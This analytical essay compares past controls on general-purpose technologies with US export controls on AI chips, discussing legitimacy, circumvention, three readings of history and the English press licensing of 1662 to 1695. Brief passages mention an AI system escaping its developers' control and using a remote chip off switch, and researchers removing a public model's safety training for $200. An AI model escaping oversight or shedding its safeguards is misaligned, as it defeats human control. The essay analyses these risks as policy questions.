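# Legitimacy and circumvention in past controls on general-purpose technologies, and what they imply for AI compute controls

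## Controls on general-purpose technologies and how they are resisted

A general-purpose technology is one with many uses across the economy, such as the printing press, electricity, radio or the computer. Economists usually add that it gets better and cheaper over time and leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Governments have tried to control several such technologies because they were alarmed by a few of the uses. They licensed printing presses and radio transmitters, restricted exports of fast computers and encryption, and supported locks built into devices. Some of these controls collapsed, while others are still in force. Since 2022 the United States has also controlled the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence, and people on every side of that policy now cite the older cases in their arguments.

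Controlling a general-purpose technology differs from controlling a weapon with a single use. If two governments agree to scrap their missiles, civilian users lose nothing, and each side can count the other's silos from orbit. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, contrasts fixed missiles with biotechnology, where one fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the plant around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places AI computing between the two because a cluster of thousands of chips is a large industrial installation and hard to hide, but the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

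A control on the harmful uses of a general-purpose technology also burdens the harmless ones, because telling them apart requires forms, delays and inspections. Most of the people who bear this burden have done nothing wrong. They are numerous, often have money, and now have a reason to resent the control. A ban on a single-purpose technology, such as missile silos, doesn't create this kind of opposition.

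### What AI chips are and why governments control them

AI chips are high-end data-centre processors descended from graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, and researchers began using them to train neural networks around 2010 to 2012. AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. Large clusters are easy to detect because they draw a lot of power, and a few companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the supply of the machines that print the chips. The paper also lists things that could weaken this case: algorithms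 that need less compute, narrow but dangerous models that need little, and the incentive that any control gives people to get round it.

The United States has restricted the sale of these chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced the rules on 7 October. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls, which require government permission to send an item, or knowledge of it, to foreign countries or persons. The rules covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and items for Chinese supercomputers. They also covered equipment and American help for making advanced chips in China, since a country that can make its own has little need to import them. Officials mainly cited military uses, including weapons of mass destruction,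 battlefield planning and autonomous systems, but also cited surveillance and other human rights abuses.

### Points of control

The point of control is where a rule applies, which can be the maker, the device, the border, the user or the use. The American rules and related proposals include an example of each.

- Maker: foreign chip foundries must investigate who owns the companies whose chips they produce.
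- Device: engineers could build a chip with a physical limit on how many others it can connect to.
- Border: an exporter needs a licence to ship an advanced AI chip to China.
- User: suppliers need a licence to send certain foreign-made items to 28 named Chinese organisations on the Entity List, a US register of restricted foreign parties.
- Use: a supplier needs a licence for items destined for a supercomputer in China, whoever owns it.

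The device example is a proposal that Sastry and colleagues discuss. The maker example comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule refers to "SI" chips throughout because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The border, user and use examples date from October 2022, and a single shipment can fall under all three controls.

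Choosing among these points means trading ease of enforcement against precision. A rule on makers needs few inspectors, because few firms can make an advanced chip, but it affects all of those firms' customers. A rule on use affects only the conduct that worries the government, but it is the hardest to enforce. Daley notes that a monitor might want to see chip inventories, the connections between chips, how busy they are, the network traffic and the workload itself just to check that a training run stayed below an agreed size. A company or an army might reasonably object to showing a rival any of that.

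Exemptions can reduce the burden of controls. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing, and the November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what an online shop or a social network shows each customer. But every exemption also gives a firm that wants chips for a forbidden purpose a reason to claim a permitted one.

### Two senses of legitimacy

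Arguments about controls often confuse two meanings of "legitimacy". One is lawful authority, meaning that the body that made a rule had the legal power to make it. The bureau's 2022 rules had a statutory basis from the start, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The other meaning is acceptance by the people who must obey the rule or enforce it. In the National Institute of Justice's *Legitimacy and Community Cooperation With Law Enforcement*, a discussion of the psychologist Tom Tyler's research, the host used this second meaning, describing legitimacy as a sense of obligation to obey or defer to an authority. A rule can be lawful without being widely accepted, as when a council has the power to set a low speed limit on an empty road but nearly everyone drives faster.

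Officials can follow the law and still lose acceptance if people think the process was unfair. Tyler (2015), writing about policing, gives procedural justice, meaning how fair people judge the process to be, a central role in shaping legitimacy. American export law requires little of this, as the 2018 Act exempts export control rules from the usual requirements for notice, public participation and a delay before taking effect. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on some chips for China through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on the day it was published. The bureau did invite comments on the rules of October 2022 and November 2026, but the deadlines fell weeks after the rules took effect. This haste has a decent defence, since advance notice would give buyers time to stockpile, but companies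 that first learn of a rule on the day it takes effect have had no say in it.

### Evasion, workaround and substitution

Circumvention is the general word for getting round a control. It takes three forms, and they call for different remedies.

Evasion means breaking the rule, for example by smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that restricted chips from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, have still ended up in China.

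A workaround keeps to the letter of the rule. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes one, in which a Chinese company that could not legally buy a cutting-edge Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said the November rule was meant to close this gap. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of compute to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers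 got 90 days to obtain a licence. The same rental can therefore be a lawful workaround in October and evasion by the following spring.

Substitution means replacing the controlled item with something else. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the restrictions may be doing for the Chinese chip makers Huawei and Cambricon what subsidies could not. Castellano writes for investors, and the $70 billion is the size of an opportunity, which is weaker evidence than a count of chips delivered. Substitution is a familiar mechanism, though, and it depends on foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get an equivalent item from outside the controlling countries. US regulations make some allowance for foreign availability in the controls on supercomputers and chip-making, under which officials judge a license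 application case by case if an unrestricted foreign-made item performs the same function.

A government can respond to evasion with more enforcement and to workarounds by redrafting its rules. It has less control over substitution, because the substitute may come from people its laws do not reach. This is partly why the 2022 rules covered chip-making equipment as well as chips.

### How acceptance affects circumvention

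People who reject a rule tend to evade it more, report evasion by others less, and lobby against it. Most of the evidence comes from policing. Sunshine and Tyler, in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, measured closely matching behaviours: compliance with the law, cooperation with the police, and willingness to support policies that give the police more power. Tyler concludes from research of this type that perceived legitimacy shapes compliance and cooperation at least as much as fear of punishment does. A comparison in *Rebuilding trust between police communities through procedural justice reconciliation* (2020) ranks legitimacy as the strongest influence on obeying the law, reporting crimes, testifying in court, and taking a grievance to the police instead of seeking revenge.

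It is uncertain how much of this research applies to chip controls, because it concerns residents and their own police. An exporter weighs a large profit against a possible penalty, and a buyer in Beijing has no duty to obey the US Congress and may even consider evasion patriotic. Acceptance probably matters most among the people between them, such as freight agents, data centre managers and customs officers in third countries, who notice an odd order and decide whether to report it.

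Washington has relied on pressure to secure cooperation abroad. Under an October 2022 policy, if a foreign government's inaction delays an American check on a company for 60 days, the Bureau of Industry and Security puts the company on its Unverified List, and a further 60-day process can move it to the Entity List. The November 2026 rule goes further by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. It also imposes new licence requirements on advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but generally exempts American-owned companies there if exporters meet reporting requirements. Threats can produce cooperation without acceptance, as long as someone monitors compliance. Local firms may well object to needing a licence when their American-owned neighbours do not.

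Circumvention also weakens a control's legitimacy. An exporter who refuses a suspicious order and then sees a competitor fill it has less reason to refuse the next one.

### Durability

Durability is how long a control keeps a useful effect, which may be much shorter than the life of the law behind it. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its end that May but formally rescinded it only in November 2026, saying the rule "has never been enforced". An effect can also outlast its law, for example if a ban sets a rival back two years and the rival never recovers the lost time.

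Leakage alone is therefore poor evidence that a control failed. Suppose a buyer wants 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, and smugglers deliver 20,000 at $60,000 each. The buyer has a fifth of what it wanted, at double the price per chip. Whether the control worked depends on what the buyer would have done with the other 80,000. If 20,000 chips are enough to train the one military system that the government feared, the control has failed at that purpose, even while it slows a whole commercial industry.

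A government's decision to repeal or relax a control is weak evidence that the control failed. Before January 2026, US officials presumed that they would refuse a licence to sell China the Nvidia H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security then changed its policy, and officials now judge applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case. The exporter may send China no more than half the number it ships to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips first. Officials still presume that they will refuse licences for anything stronger. The change could mean that the old policy had failed, or that it had served its purpose and the chip was old enough to release.

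A more useful question is what a control delayed, for whom, and what burdens it imposed. Answering it requires estimating what would have happened without the control. A US official said in October 2022 that China had already "poured resources" into supercomputing, so some of the growth of its chip industry would have come anyway. Delay also falls unevenly. An army that gets first pick of smuggled chips may lose no time while a university laboratory loses years. Official figures on the burdens can be very narrow. For example, the bureau estimated that its January 2026 change would bring 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork. Such figures leave out sales lost to foreign rivals and experiments never run for lack of chips.

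### The main cases

This table shows legal and commercial outcomes. A control that ended may still have benefited those who imposed it while it lasted.

| Case | Dates | Item controlled | Point of control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English press licensing | 1662–1695, with a gap from 1679 to 1685 | Printing presses and printed works | User and use | Parliament let the law lapse |
| US radio licensing | 1912 to now | Radio transmitters | User | Still stands, though regulators dropped individual licences for citizens band radio in 1983 |
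| Export limits on computers | Cold War to now | Fast computers | Border | Governments raised the performance limit repeatedly |
| US export limits on encryption | Cold War to now | Encryption products and software | Border | The government lifted most of them in 2000 |
| Clipper chip | 1993 to about 1996 | Encryption in telephones | Device | Few people bought it, and the government gave it up |
| Legal backing for copy locks in the US | 1998 to now | Discs, consoles and other devices | Device | Owners broke many of the locks; the law still stands |
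| US export controls on AI chips | October 2022 to now | AI chips and the equipment to make them | Border, user and use; makers too | In force; looser for some chips since January 2026, tighter on remote access since November 2026 |

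## Three readings of the historical record

People who cite these cases in the argument over AI chips mostly draw one of three conclusions. The futility reading is that controls on general-purpose technologies fail, and hurt the people who obey them. The delay reading is that a control on a scarce physical good gains useful time, even though some of the good gets past it. The power reading is that effective controls are the ones to worry about, because they give somebody lasting power over a technology that everyone needs.

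Few writers hold any of these three arguments in a pure form. Sastry and colleagues made the first full case for governing AI through compute, and their paper also contains one of the more thorough lists of reasons to fear doing so. But the arguments rest on different premises, which can be tested against the historical record.

### The futility reading

1. Many countries have the skills to make or copy a general-purpose technology, so a buyer whom one country refuses can find or build a substitute.
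2. The list of controlled items grows, because civilian and military uses overlap and politicians gain by looking tough.
3. A longer list is harder to enforce and costs allies more trade, so goods leak and allies drift away.
4. Firms that obey lose sales, and the research those sales would have paid for, while their foreign rivals gain customers.
5. Therefore, over a decade or so, the control leaves its target about as capable as it would have been anyway, and leaves the country that imposed it weaker.

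In CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes how others replaced technology that the United States restricted. In the late 1990s the United States stopped exporting satellites and their components to China, and applied the ban to European satellites containing American parts. The European Union subsidised its own components industry, foreign manufacturers advertised satellites free of American controls, and smaller American suppliers left the business. The United States also refused to sell drones to Turkey, which then built a drone industry that now competes with the American one. Lewis argues that the spread of technical skill over thirty years has left the United States much less able to deny anyone an important technology.

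Lewis accepts that controls have worked in a few cases, such as designs for parts of military jet engines, where the buyer needs know-how that doesn't come with the product. Lewis also accepts that controls can make a rival's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but not enough to outweigh the damage at home. Much of the argument depends on that last claim, which a list of failures can't establish. Some of the damage at home also had other causes. Lewis blames export controls for driving American machine-tool makers out of business after the 1980s, but those firms were also losing customers to Japanese competitors.

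Satellite navigation is harder to dismiss, because the countries that built substitutes included allies whom nobody was trying to restrict. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou, and Russia restored GLONASS, together spending tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the possibility of denial was enough to prompt these efforts.

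*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) makes the fullest case that controls spread. It compares the chip controls with CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had promised a "small yard" with a high fence, meaning tight controls on a few technologies, but the controls expanded. In October 2023 officials adjusted the performance thresholds for chips and extended licensing to 43 more countries. In December 2024 they added 24 types of chip-making equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need. An official who had served under Biden told Lind and Mastanduno that keeping the yard small was a daily battle inside the government.

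Part of that growth was a response to workarounds. The government has to extend the control to keep it working, but each extension strains the coalition. Lind and Mastanduno think the strain will be worse than in the Cold War. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most a tenth of the allies' total, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. CoCom's decisions also bound all its members at once, but Washington now negotiates with one government at a time. Chinese firms have used the gaps to stockpile lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips.

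Trade figures reflect some of the substitution. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), China's imports of chip-making equipment reached a record $51.1 billion, while the American share of those imports fell from 23 to 9 per cent over ten years. Chinese suppliers' share of their home market rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025.

The Internet Governance Project cites Federal Reserve economists who estimate that American companies affected by export controls since 2010 lost $158 billion in market value, while the Chinese targets lost $18 billion. The American companies' revenue fell by an average of 8.9 per cent. The market losses cannot show that the policy backfired, because they reflect only the profits that investors expected to lose. The policy was meant to deny computing power to the Chinese army, and the losses don't measure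 any computing power it went without.

A better version of the complaint concerns research. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, argue that firms invest in research according to the size of their market, so an export control acts as a tax on the companies whose lead it is meant to protect. They grant that in the short run, with chip factories running at full capacity, a chip refused to China goes to another buyer, but they point out that firms plan research around the sales they expect years ahead.

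Those who hold the futility reading also point to the success of Chinese AI. A commentary in Lawfare calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template", because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese models that anyone can download rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. But that traffic partly reflects price, and the gap might have narrowed more without controls. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that scarcity may even have sped up Chinese innovation by forcing engineers to write more efficient code. That may be true in places, but if the chip shortage helped on balance, Chinese firms would be unlikely to spend so much effort and money trying to end it.

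### The delay reading

1. The most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, and a developer with more chips can build and run better systems.
2. A chip is a physical object, so its holder can keep others from using it and officials can count it.
3. A handful of firms control the hardest steps in making these chips, and a rival would need many years to match them.
4. A control on chips can therefore make a buyer wait longer, pay more and make do with less, even if some chips leak.
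5. Governments can use the time gained to prepare for what the technology will do once it spreads.
6. Therefore controls on AI chips are worth having for as long as these conditions last.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) supports the link between chips and capability by citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, and reports that the relationship has held while compute grew by fifteen orders of magnitude. A range that wide makes a high correlation easier to get. The correlation is good evidence that a developer with a thousandth of the compute will fall behind, but much weaker evidence that a developer with half will.

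Sastry and colleagues explain that physical form matters because, unlike a published algorithm, a chip can't be used by two laboratories at the same time. The supply chain also has few alternatives at its narrowest points. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips that contract manufacturers produced, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were about one in 400,000 of all the chips made in 2022. Controlling such rare chips burdens far fewer harmless users than Cold War limits on personal computers did, which weakens the usual objection to controlling a general-purpose technology.

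How much delay such a control buys depends on how fast developers learn to do more with less. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Suppose a control leaves a developer with a fraction *f* of the compute it would otherwise have had, and suppose its compute then stays flat. It must wait for algorithms to make up the difference, which takes

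delay in months = 8 × log₂(1/*f*)

With half the compute, the developer reaches a given capability eight months late, with a fifth about 19 months late, and with a tenth about 27 months late. This estimate is crude. Domestically made chips would shorten the delay, and having fewer chips for experiments could lengthen it, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Still, the formula shows why even a severe shortage delays the developer by only a year or two.

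The same arithmetic explains why Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls may determine when actors get a capability, not whether they get it. However, they add that while matching last year's best system takes less compute each year, building this year's takes more, so a control could still affect who is at the frontier long after it has stopped affecting who has a useful model.

The historical support for the delay reading comes mainly from CoCom. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry, who is also the compute paper's lead author, acknowledge extensive smuggling and evasion but still judge that "for all intents and purposes, it worked." They later call the results mixed, and describe Soviet agencies bidding against one another for the same Western machines. A truck factory, military plants and the state tourist company all sought one IBM computer. Lind and Mastanduno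 draw the opposite lesson from the same facts, arguing that the Soviet Union got much of the technology it wanted but couldn't make good use of it. If that was the main cause of Soviet backwardness, the embargo deserves less of the credit, and China, whose firms absorb foreign technology very well, is a poor candidate for a similar embargo.

The premise with the least support is that governments will use the time gained. Sastry and colleagues want society to build defences during that time, using the large computers that governments can supervise to prepare for dangerous systems that will later run on small ones. The Internet Governance Project doubts that the time is worth much, and finds it hard to see how a lead of six or nine months in chips would decide a war between the United States and China. By the formula above, roughly halving a rival's compute would produce a delay of that length.

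### Comparing chips with uranium

Supporters of the delay reading often compare AI chips with uranium, the material behind the most successful technology controls in history. Sastry and colleagues set out the comparison in terms of production. Miners extract uranium ore, and plants enrich it to a low level for power stations or a high level for bombs. Factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models of lower or higher capability. Both processes are slow, expensive and hard to hide, and both have civilian and military products. They note that a chip is strictly more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. In that version of the comparison, the data centre corresponds to the enrichment plant and data to the ore.

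Hendrycks and colleagues want to treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium", a comparison that matters because nuclear controls have a long record. Governments and international inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material from the mine onwards, using serial numbers, seals, cameras and visits. They watch enrichment plants most closely, since these determine how quickly a state could make enough material for one bomb. North Korea built a bomb despite the controls, but few states have acquired one and no terrorist group has used one. Under the chip proposal, sellers would need a licence naming each chip and its recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records, and officials would verify that chips declared obsolete were destroyed.

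Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, and they hope China will guard its own chips for the same reason Russia guards its uranium. One can therefore accept their analogy and still reject an embargo on China.

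Chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in that some steps in making an AI chip have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59. But chips are harder to detect in transit, because they don't give off radiation that a detector at a port can pick up, as uranium does. Control is also harder because a capable model has thousands of uses, while enriched uranium has few. Sastry and colleagues give most weight to the fact that a stolen model is more useful than a stolen bomb design. The design is of little use without the nuclear material, but anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can skip the training and run the model on far less hardware.

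Nuclear and chip controls differ in two further ways. A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium is as dangerous now as it was in 1945, so the rules about it can stay the same, while a limit on chips goes out of date within a few years. Nuclear controls also have nearly worldwide consent, since almost every state has signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which those without the bomb accept inspection in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The chip controls are American law, and the countries they restrict never agreed to them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the comparison with nuclear bombs "lousy". He has a commercial interest in rejecting it, but the comparison is weak with regard to consent.

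### The power reading

1. People do much of their work, politics and private life through computers, so anyone who can watch or stop computing has power over all of these.
2. A control on computing works only if somebody can see who has the machines and can refuse or disable them.
3. Those abilities serve a bad purpose as readily as a good one, and they pass to whoever next takes office or breaks in.
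4. Governments seldom give up such abilities when the original danger fades, and they find new uses for them.
5. Therefore a control becomes more dangerous the better it works, and it may do more lasting harm than the technology would have done.

Civil-liberties groups have long made this argument about phones and games consoles that give the maker more control than the owner. A lock that stops someone copying a film can also stop them installing a messaging app that their government dislikes.

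Sastry and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that compute governance could infringe civil liberties and "entrench authoritarian regimes". A register of who uses large computers, and for what, would attract spies and thieves. Large companies might capture the regulator and turn it on their competitors. If officials can disable chips remotely, a hacker or an AI system that has escaped its developers' control could also use that switch. On this risk they cite the security engineers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, who asked in 2010 who would control the off switch in networked electricity meters.

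One speculative design in their paper shows how hard the problem is to solve through engineering. A very large training run could start only after several parties had signed it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. This would spread power by preventing a reckless developer from acting alone, but it would also concentrate power in a small new group by giving every signatory a veto over technical progress.

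There is some evidence that governments find new uses for controls. Lind and Mastanduno note that the 2018 law behind the chip controls has no expiry date, and that Washington has used its list of restricted Chinese firms to respond to surveillance of the Uyghurs, sales to Iran and a spy balloon. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. By August it had reversed the decision, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. Such a bargain had little to do with the military danger that officials cited when the controls began. Controls can also affect users in friendly countries. After a US order in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models worldwide, and Woodward and Rogoyski infer that any government relying on such a model can lose it without notice.

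Governments do sometimes give controls up. The English press law lapsed and Washington lifted most of its limits on encryption, so the claim that governments seldom give up controls needs more support than a few examples of drift. Leaving the technology alone might also concentrate power. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a state that alone possessed AI far beyond human ability could build a surveillance regime that nobody could overthrow. If they are right, power could become concentrated with or without controls, and supporters of the power reading have to show that the regulator poses the greater risk.

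A defender of controls can also try to prevent the danger through the design of the controls. Besides exempting small-scale computing, Sastry and colleagues would use advance controls only for harms too large to repair afterwards, and would review every limit at least once a year. They also want public comment on new rules, review by courts, independent inspectors inside the regulator and protection for whistleblowers. American law exempts the existing chip controls from the requirement for public comment.

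### Common ground

The futility and power readings can both be true of the same control, because it can fail to stop some people while restricting others too much. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a country might lose access to the best American models for its own cyber defence while its attackers use downloadable models, or misuse the closed ones through ordinary commercial accounts. People who complain that controls are both useless and oppressive often mean roughly that the controls restrict those who comply but don't stop those determined to get around them.

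Controls leak under all three readings. Hendrycks and colleagues say their chip features won't give perfect security, and expect them only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. No one expects chip controls to last indefinitely either. The Internet Governance Project observes that the debate has moved from whether they can contain China to "for how long". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also describes the aim as slowing China and giving the United States time, but predicts that controls will fail even at that if Washington relies on them alone.

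There is also wide agreement that ideas are harder to control than machines, that a narrow control is more likely to work than a broad one, and that a control needs the cooperation of other countries that make the item. Galeev and Sastry quote Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, who compared acting alone to "damming half the river."

### Where the readings part

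Eight disagreements remain, and past cases bear on all of them.

1. What ends a control? On the futility reading, substitutes do. On the delay reading, officials release an item once it no longer matters, while the power reading expects a control to continue until a legislature or a court stops it. Bloomfield and Gordon offer another explanation, which is money. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65 per cent of American research and development, and technology firms had no wish to anger their biggest backer. By 2024 its share was 19 per cent. In 2022, meanwhile, Chinese orders made up more than a fifth of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. They think controls now waver because the firms that bear the cost can lobby against them, and they propose tax credits to buy the firms' support.

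2. How much disobedience can a control survive? If ordinary people must obey for it to work, open defiance could finish it. If only a few large firms must obey, it could survive a great deal of petty cheating. The power reading adds a complication, because widespread disobedience gives a government a reason to stop relying on people's consent and build the rule into the machine.

3. Do numerical limits keep pace with the technology? Lewis says that American limits on computer speed in the 1990s needed constant revision, and that buyers got round them by linking slower chips together. Sastry and colleagues' annual review is meant to solve the first of these problems. A limit that nobody revises also gives the power reading something to work with, since faster machines bring more and more ordinary users under a rule written for a few.

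4. Does copying defeat the control? Encryption spread through academic papers and free software at almost no cost, and on the futility reading AI will do the same. The delay reading replies that nobody can download a chip. Both are right about different parts of AI, and the parts interact. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from a model that Meta had released publicly, using one graphics processor and $200.

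5. What will courts protect? The power reading looks to judges, and to laws such as Montana's Right to Compute Act, for a brake that officials can't remove. If courts treat running a program as a form of speech, controls on the use of computers face a much harder test than controls on shipping them. The delay reading is safest where the government restricts a physical object at a border.

6. Will buyers accept features that a government wants in their chips? Many proposals for tighter control assume that they will. On the futility reading customers will go elsewhere, and Nvidia, which has publicly promised "no backdoors", evidently thinks they might. Someone who holds the power reading worries more that buyers will shrug and accept.

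7. Do locks hold against the person who has the device? A chip that checks its own location is in the hands of someone with time, tools and a motive to deceive it. If one skilled team can break the lock and share the method, the feature delays nobody for long. If each chip takes weeks of separate work, it may deter anyone who wants thousands. A lock could also hold against ordinary owners and fail against a foreign intelligence service, which would be the worst result on any of the readings.

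8. How much leakage matters? That depends on whom the control is meant to stop, since a trickle of chips too small to supply a whole economy may be plenty for a terrorist group or a single weapons laboratory. The uranium comparison cuts against its own supporters here: nuclear inspectors worry about losing kilograms, and nobody tracking AI chips can yet account for them with anything like that precision.

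## Why English press licensing ended

English governments required printers to get official approval for books, with interruptions, from the reign of Henry VIII until 1695, when Parliament let the last licensing law expire. Historians disagree about why. Some credit arguments for liberty, and others credit readers and tradesmen who were tired of paying for a monopoly. The case is directly relevant to what ends a control, because licensing ended while the printing press still had no substitute and the government still cared what people printed.

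### How licensing worked

The Crown built the system around the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. In 1557 Queen Mary granted the Company a charter, which it had wanted since at least 1542, according to the online archive Primary Sources on Copyright. *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England* (Robertson, 2009) describes the charter as a bargain in which the Company got a monopoly on the print trade and in return helped the government stop seditious books.

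Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury, added detailed rules. Its 1586 decree confined printing almost entirely to London, where officials could watch it. Its 1637 decree specified who had to approve each kind of book and capped the number of master printers and type founders. Parliament abolished the court in 1641 but passed its own licensing ordinance two years later. After the monarchy returned in 1660, Charles II told the Commons that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had helped cause the civil war. Parliament responded with the Licensing Act of 1662. Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) describes the act as largely a return to the 1637 decree, with milder penalties. The controls now rested on a statute, which made their lawful authority hard to question but did not ensure that people accepted them.

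A publisher who obeyed the Act went through these steps:

1. The publisher took the manuscript to a licenser. The Lord Chancellor oversaw law books, the secretaries of state oversaw history and politics, and the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London oversaw most of the rest.
2. The licenser read it and, if satisfied, approved it for a fee. The Act set no limit on the fee.
3. The publisher entered the title in the Stationers' register, which also recorded who owned the right to print it.
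4. A master printer printed the book and put his name on it. The Act allowed only twenty printing offices in London.
5. Royal messengers or the Company's officers could search houses and shops for books that had skipped these steps.

Other clauses required foreign books to enter through London unless the importer had a special licence, and required any smith who made ironwork for a press to tell the Company.

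### Why the guild policed its own trade

The register turned a licence into property, because a stationer who entered a title there owned the right to print it indefinitely. An illegal printer was therefore a competitor as well as a possible rebel. *Cum privilegio* (Nipps, 2014) describes a search in which officers took away an almanac called *Poore Robin*, whose printer had infringed the Company's exclusive right to print almanacs.

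In 1643 Henry Parker, petitioning on the Stationers' behalf, told Parliament that they enforced the rules half-heartedly partly because they lacked "true encouragement", by which he meant a secure monopoly. Bloomfield and Gordon similarly propose winning chip firms' support with tax credits. Chip firms start from a worse position, though, because export controls take customers away from them, while press licensing gave the Stationers a protected market.

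The decree and the Act also included provisions for employing journeymen, the trade's hired workmen, who might otherwise have taken illegal jobs when they couldn't find legal ones.

Even so, the guild enforced the rules unreliably. Forbidden books sold at high prices, and stationers who heard about a search could warn their friends. Roger L'Estrange, the chief licenser for much of the period, considered the stationers the main obstacle to controlling the press. Reutcke (2020), in *‘Very Knaves Besides’*, found that the Company, L'Estrange and the Bishop of London each used the Act for their own purposes and at times quietly let the trade in illegal Catholic books continue. Reutcke suggests that this flexibility encouraged Parliament to keep renewing the Act.

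### How much printing escaped

London had far more presses than the law allowed. Nipps thinks perhaps three times the permitted twenty were running in the years after 1662, and about 45 printing houses were operating by 1695. Illegal printers left their names off their work or gave a false place of printing. For example, a standard catalogue lists one 1676 translation of the Catholic mass as printed in Antwerp, while state papers describe a London printing. Other forbidden books came in by sea.

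No historian has a sound figure for the share of titles that nobody licensed. N. H. Keeble, whom Robertson quotes, calls it "impossible to compute". The Stationers' register is a poor guide because many unregistered books were legal. Nipps finds that far more unregistered than registered titles reached the market in the Act's first year, for which a catalogue of surviving works lists almost 1,500 titles. But publishers often got a licence and then skipped the register to save the fourpenny fee, and at least 148 unregistered books from 1676 carry genuine licences.

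The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie found that officials objected to about 400 of an estimated 100,000 titles from 1641 to 1700, or 0.4 per cent, and concluded that fear of the courts hardly affected the trade. Robertson searched more archives and counted at least 2,500 such titles against roughly 90,600 surviving titles, or about 2.75 per cent. Neither figure measures evasion, because both count only works that officials noticed, and both leave out books that authors were too afraid to write.

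Officials rarely cared about a missing licence in itself. The book historian Michael Treadwell, whose finding Robertson largely accepts, found no sign that they ever brought charges under the 1662 Act against an unlicensed but otherwise harmless work. A missing licence was easy to prove, so they used it against books they disliked for other reasons. The system could therefore operate despite widespread petty disobedience, and it was in force for about 27 years in all.

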